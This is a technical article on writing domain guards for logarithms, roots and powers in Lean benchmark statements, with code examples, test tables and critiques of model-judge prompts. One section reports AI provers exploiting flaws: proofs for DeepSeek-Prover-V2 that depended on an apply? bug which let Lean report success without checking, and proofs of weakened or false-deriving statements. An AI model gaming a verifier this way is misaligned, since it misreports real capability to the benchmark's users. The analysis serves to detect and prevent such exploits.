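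Language models that compare statements can also be too lenient even when they are given no wrong rule. In tests by Ospanov and colleagues, an automatic judge accepted 97.5% of Herald's translations of the original miniF2F test problems, while human experts accepted 62.7%.

### Have provers exploited these values?

Trained provers have exploited other defects. Besides the CombiBench proof that derives `False` from a badly stated period, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. Before version 4.20.0, this bug could make Lean report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench, a benchmark of university-level contest problems.

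They also write that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, solved Erdős Problem 124 by exploiting a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* instead reports that the formal statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not use it.

None of the exploits that Ammanamanchi and colleagues document uses a junk value of the logarithm, the square root or a real power. *Seed-Prover 1.5* mentions that faulty formalizations let the system prove trivial or simplified versions of some Erdős problems, but it omits these problems from its list of results and does not describe the faults. In the documented miniF2F failures with logarithms and powers, by contrast, provers could not prove `amc12a_2020_p10` or the cube-root problem because both statements were false.

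This is weak evidence that such exploits are rare. The audit's domain checker examines statements rather than the proofs that models produce, and Lean's kernel accepts proofs that use log 0 = 0. Training doesn't discourage such proofs either. The model that writes Lean proofs for Seed-Prover 1.5 receives +1 for any proof that Lean accepts and −1 otherwise.

Its developers also remove training problems that an earlier version of the model cannot prove under any of their prompts, which should eliminate false statements. They remove problems that it proves more than three times, which should eliminate most trivial ones. A problem that a junk value makes only somewhat easier could pass both filters.

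Provers can also help find faulty statements. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on their collection to look for proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalizations.

One could also search existing proofs for uses of junk values. A proof that depends on one will often use a lemma such as `Real.log_zero`, `Real.log_neg_eq_log`, `Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos` or `Real.rpow_def_of_neg`. The lemma's name normally remains in the proof object that Lean assembles, even when `simp` applies the lemma automatically. A person would still have to read the proof to tell whether it is an exploit, because an honest proof of an unguarded statement may need the same lemma to rule out negative numbers.

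## Writing the domain into the statement

A formalizer can prevent most of these errors by writing out the conditions that a contest problem leaves implicit. Each logarithm, root or power needs its own condition, and a correct condition in the wrong place can still leave the theorem false, vacuous or too easy.

### The guard for each function

In this table, a is the whole argument, such as x + 3, and not just the variable.

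| Expression | Guard |
|---|---|
| log a | 0 < a |
| log_b a (`logb b a`) | 0 < b, b ≠ 1 and 0 < a |
| √a | 0 ≤ a |
| a^y for a fixed y that is not an integer | 0 < a (if y > 0, 0 ≤ a is enough) |
| c/a | a ≠ 0 |
| cube root of a | none, but replace a^(1/3) as shown below |

Nested logarithms need a guard at every level. The AMC equation log₂(log₁₆ x) = log₄(log₄ x) has 256 as its only solution when the statement includes both the inner guard, 0 < x, and the outer guards, 0 < log₁₆ x and 0 < log₄ x. With only the inner guard, the equation has other solutions, and the outer guards alone allow −256 as well as 256.

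Copying the argument into the guard is better than solving for the variable. The repair by Cao and colleagues, 1 < n, is correct, but a contestant has to derive it from 0 < log₄ n. Writing 0 < log₄ n in the statement leaves that step to the prover. A reviewer can also compare an unsolved guard with the source at a glance.

Requiring a positive base can be too strict when the exponent varies. In the puzzle (x² − 5x + 5)^(x² − 11x + 30) = 1, this requirement excludes the correct solutions 2 and 3. The condition "the base is positive or the exponent is an integer" keeps them and excludes every spurious solution.

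To recover a solution that x^(1/3) has lost, a formalizer can name the cube root u and require u³ = x. The exercise x^(2/3) + x^(1/3) = 2 then becomes:

```lean
theorem cube_root_sum :
    {x : ℝ | ∃ u : ℝ, u ^ 3 = x ∧ u ^ 2 + u = 2} =
      {1, -8} := by
  sorry
```

A statement can replace the cube root of x with a real u satisfying u³ = x. Every real x has exactly one such u, and the exponents are natural numbers, so *rpow* does not appear. The same change repairs the miniF2F problem whose answer is 5778, with no condition on the sign of r. A fourth root also needs the condition 0 ≤ u, because both 2 and −2 satisfy u⁴ = 16.

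### Where the guard goes

In a "find all x" problem, the guards belong inside the solution set:

```lean
theorem log_sum_set :
    {x : ℝ | 0 < x ∧ 0 < x + 3 ∧
      Real.log x + Real.log (x + 3) = Real.log 4} =
      {1} := by
  sorry
```

To prove that the two sets are equal, a prover must show that every solution is 1 and that 1 is a solution, guards included. Many formalizers instead make the guards separate hypotheses:

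```lean
theorem log_sum_iff (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) (hx3 : 0 < x + 3) :
    Real.log x + Real.log (x + 3) = Real.log 4 ↔
      x = 1 ∨ x = -4 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". This theorem is true even though its goal lists −4, the root that students discard, because `hx` already excludes that value. If the guards were inside the set instead, the answer {1, −4} would be false.

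A separate hypothesis can also reveal part of the correct answer, as `0 ≤ x + 1` does in IMO 1962 Problem 2. The inequality √(x − 1) < 3 has the answer 1 ≤ x < 10. The hypothesis 0 ≤ x − 1 already supplies the lower bound, so even the incomplete answer x < 10 gives a true equivalence. Moving the guard into the set makes the lower bound part of the answer, so a prover that has to supply the answer must include it, though the bound is no harder to prove.

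In a functional equation, the guard goes under the quantifier:

```lean
theorem f_three_guarded (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ x : ℝ, 0 ≤ x →
      f (Real.sqrt x + 1) = x + 2 * Real.sqrt x) :
    f 3 = 8 := by
  sorry
```

Setting x = 4 gives f(3) = 8, as on paper. If x were a variable of the theorem and `0 ≤ x` a hypothesis, both placed before `h`, then `h` would hold for only one unknown x, and the theorem would be false. A separate hypothesis `∀ x : ℝ, 0 ≤ x` would be worse, because it is false for x = −1, so the theorem would be vacuous.

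The goal may also need a domain condition. The assumption `h` determines f(t) only for t ≥ 1, so a formalizer who asks for the whole function must restrict the goal f(t) = t² − 1 to t ≥ 1.

A guard such as `0 < x` needs an arrow (→) after it in a "for all" statement, and "and" (∧) in a "there exists" statement or a set definition. The statement `∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x → Real.log x = -x` uses the wrong connective and is trivially true, because at x = −1 the condition 0 < x is false and the implication holds whatever the logarithm is. Lean's shorthands `∃ x > (0 : ℝ), …` and `∀ x > (0 : ℝ), …` insert the right connective.

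When the problem is to find the greatest or least element of a set, the guard belongs in the definition of that set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example of this as a model of a correct translation. The problem is to find the smallest positive n with 1! · 2! ⋯ (n − 1)! > (n!)², and the Lean version states that 8 is the least element of a set whose definition begins with `0 < n`. The guard is redundant here because both sides equal 1 at n = 0, so the inequality already excludes 0.

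A guard is redundant if the other conditions imply it. In `log_sum_set`, 0 < x implies 0 < x + 3. For √(√x − 2), the outer guard √x ≥ 2 implies x ≥ 4, and so the inner guard x ≥ 0. In a solution set, a redundant guard is harmless and saves the reader from checking that the other conditions imply it. As a hypothesis, it can save the prover work, which is why Ospanov and colleagues deleted three such conditions from an AIME problem.

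### A complete rewrite

Suppose a problem asks for all real x with log_x(x + 6) < 2. For x > 1 the inequality means x + 6 < x², so x > 3. For 0 < x < 1 the logarithm is decreasing in its argument, so the inequality means x + 6 > x², which always holds there. The answer is 0 < x < 1 or x > 3. An unguarded version reads:

```lean
theorem log_base (x : ℝ) (h : Real.logb x (x + 6) < 2) :
    (0 < x ∧ x < 1) ∨ 3 < x := by
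  sorry
```

The base x requires the guards 0 < x and x ≠ 1, and the argument x + 6 requires 0 < x + 6. The last guard is redundant because 0 < x implies it.

**The domain conditions can go in the solution set.** In Mathlib, `Set.Ioo 0 1` is the set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and `Set.Ioi 3` is the set of numbers greater than 3.

```lean
theorem log_base_set :
    {x : ℝ | 0 < x ∧ x ≠ 1 ∧ 0 < x + 6 ∧
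      Real.logb x (x + 6) < 2} =
      Set.Ioo 0 1 ∪ Set.Ioi 3 := by
  sorry
```

The points to test are the boundary points of the guards (−6, 0 and 1), one point outside the natural domain, the answer's endpoint 3, and a point inside each part of the answer.

| x | log_x(x + 6) in Mathlib | Less than 2? | Guards hold? | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| −1/2 | about −2.459 | yes | no | no |
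| 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1/2 | about −2.700 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 2 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | about 1.661 | yes | yes | yes |

In every row, the number is in the answer exactly when the third and fourth columns both contain "yes", as it should be. The points −6, −1/2, 0 and 1 are counterexamples to `log_base`. The base needs two guards because 1 is positive and only x ≠ 1 excludes it.

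Lean can confirm a test like this one:

```lean
example : Real.logb 1 (1 + 6) < 2 := by
  norm_num [Real.logb]
```

The keyword `example` introduces a theorem without a name. Including `Real.logb` in the brackets lets the tactic replace it with its definition.

### Types that exclude bad inputs

A formalizer can also put the condition into the type of the variable. With `NNReal`, Mathlib's name for the type ℝ≥0, the functional equation needs no guard:

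```lean
theorem f_three_typed (f : NNReal → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ x : NNReal,
      f (NNReal.sqrt x + 1) = x + 2 * NNReal.sqrt x) :
    f 3 = 8 := by
  sorry
```

Powers also behave better in ℝ≥0. Mathlib proves that (x^y)^(1/y) = x for every x in ℝ≥0 and every nonzero y, so x^(1/3) = 1 no longer has the spurious solution −8. But the type does not remove every junk value, since a negative power of 0 is still 0.

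ℝ≥0 also introduces a new junk value, because subtraction in this type stops at zero. If x has this type, x − 5 = 0 holds for every x ≤ 5. Unlike a guard, which restricts the function's argument, the type restricts the variable itself. In IMO 1962 Problem 2, x may be as low as −1, so giving x the type ℝ≥0 would lose all the negative solutions.

The right side of `h` is a real number, so Lean automatically converts x and its square root from `NNReal` to ℝ. A proof has to deal with these conversions, called coercions. Converting from `NNReal` to ℝ commutes with taking powers. For conversion from ℝ to `NNReal`, Mathlib's lemma `Real.toNNReal_rpow_of_nonneg` requires 0 ≤ x, so the guard is needed again. At x = −8 with exponent y = 1/3, taking the power first gives 1, while converting first gives 0.

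Other types can express stricter conditions. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma whose parameter α has the type `Set.Ioi (0 : ℝ)`, the positive reals, so the lemma needs no hypothesis α > 0. But where α multiplies an operator, the statement converts it twice, first to a real number and then to a scalar that may be real or complex.

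Automatic checks can also miss a guard contained in a type. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report this problem with their static checker, and report that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed these guards too when it filtered warnings about division. For a contest problem about real x, ordinary guards are usually simpler. A type such as ℝ≥0 works best when the source describes a function on the nonnegative reals and the problem involves no subtraction.

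### The policy of the inverse-problems library

Clason and colleagues describe AutoIP, a Lean library for the classical theory of inverse problems, in which one reconstructs an unknown quantity from indirect measurements. AI agents wrote the library's Lean code. The project's own definitions should introduce no new junk values, so each function is defined only on its natural domain. Its theorems must include hypotheses that rule out the junk values of Mathlib's functions.

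Mathlib avoided these hypotheses because they make proofs longer. Clason and colleagues consider the extra length unimportant now that AI agents write the proofs. Their argument applies even more clearly to benchmarks, where a formalizer writes only the statement.

AutoIP's main example is the informal lemma that if U is a finite-dimensional subspace of smaller dimension than V, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to U. The agents first measured dimension with `Module.finrank`, which is 0 for every infinite-dimensional space. The hypothesis dim U < dim V could therefore never hold for an infinite-dimensional V, so the formal lemma left out a case covered by the informal one. A guard requiring V to be finite-dimensional would only have made this omission explicit. The project switched to `Module.rank`, which has no such junk value. This is similar to replacing x^(1/3) with u³ =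 x.

AutoIP also tests its hypotheses. For each statement, a program generates two tasks for AI agents, which must find and prove one case where the hypotheses hold and one where they fail. The unguarded `f_three` is vacuous, so it would fail the first task. The unguarded `log_sum` would pass both because its equation holds at 1 and fails at 2. The tests would therefore not reveal the spurious solution −4.

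The test results also depend on which cases count. One textbook theorem in AutoIP at first passed with the zero operator. The project discovered that the theorem's hypothesis was far too restrictive only after it began to require nontrivial cases. Clason and colleagues add that the tests cannot detect a hypothesis that can hold but should not be there. A guard that reveals half the answer is such a hypothesis.

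They also compare their method with a workflow by Armstrong in which agents must justify every hypothesis as part of the informal text, part of setting up the types, or a correction the author approved. This requirement could catch an unnecessary guard, but it would not have caught the dimension error, because that hypothesis corresponds to one in the text.

### Instructions to model judges

Language models that review statements need instructions about both missing and excessive guards. The filtering prompt from Ammanamanchi and colleagues covers missing guards. It lists the guards that their static checker looks for and facts that imply them, such as 1 < x, which implies 0 < x. The model must give a one-sentence reason for its verdict. The prompt doesn't mention `logb` or real powers, or instruct the model to consider whether the missing guard changes the theorem.

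A companion prompt for division includes an instruction to look for conditions inside set and type definitions. The prompt for logarithms and roots lacks this instruction, so a model following it could overlook the guards in `log_sum_set`.

In their broader audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models the informal problem as well, with separate labels for missing and extra hypotheses. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.51 out of 1 on this category of error. F1 combines the share of real errors that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A model at this level can select statements for a person to check but cannot replace their review.

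The prompt in *Seed-Prover 1.5* requires the judge to identify a counterexample, a logical flaw or the missing hypothesis when it rejects a lemma. The prompt's section on junk values covers only lemmas that fail because of them. A judge following the prompt would have no reason to object to `log_eq_neg`, which junk values make easier to prove.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) includes a rule for judging excessive conditions in Isabelle translations of everyday sentences. A condition fails if it rules out a case that the source sentence covers, and an added description passes if it holds in every case the sentence describes. The same rule works for guards. In `log_sum`, 0 < x passes because the original equation makes sense only for positive x. In the power puzzle, requiring a positive base fails because it rules out 2 and 3.
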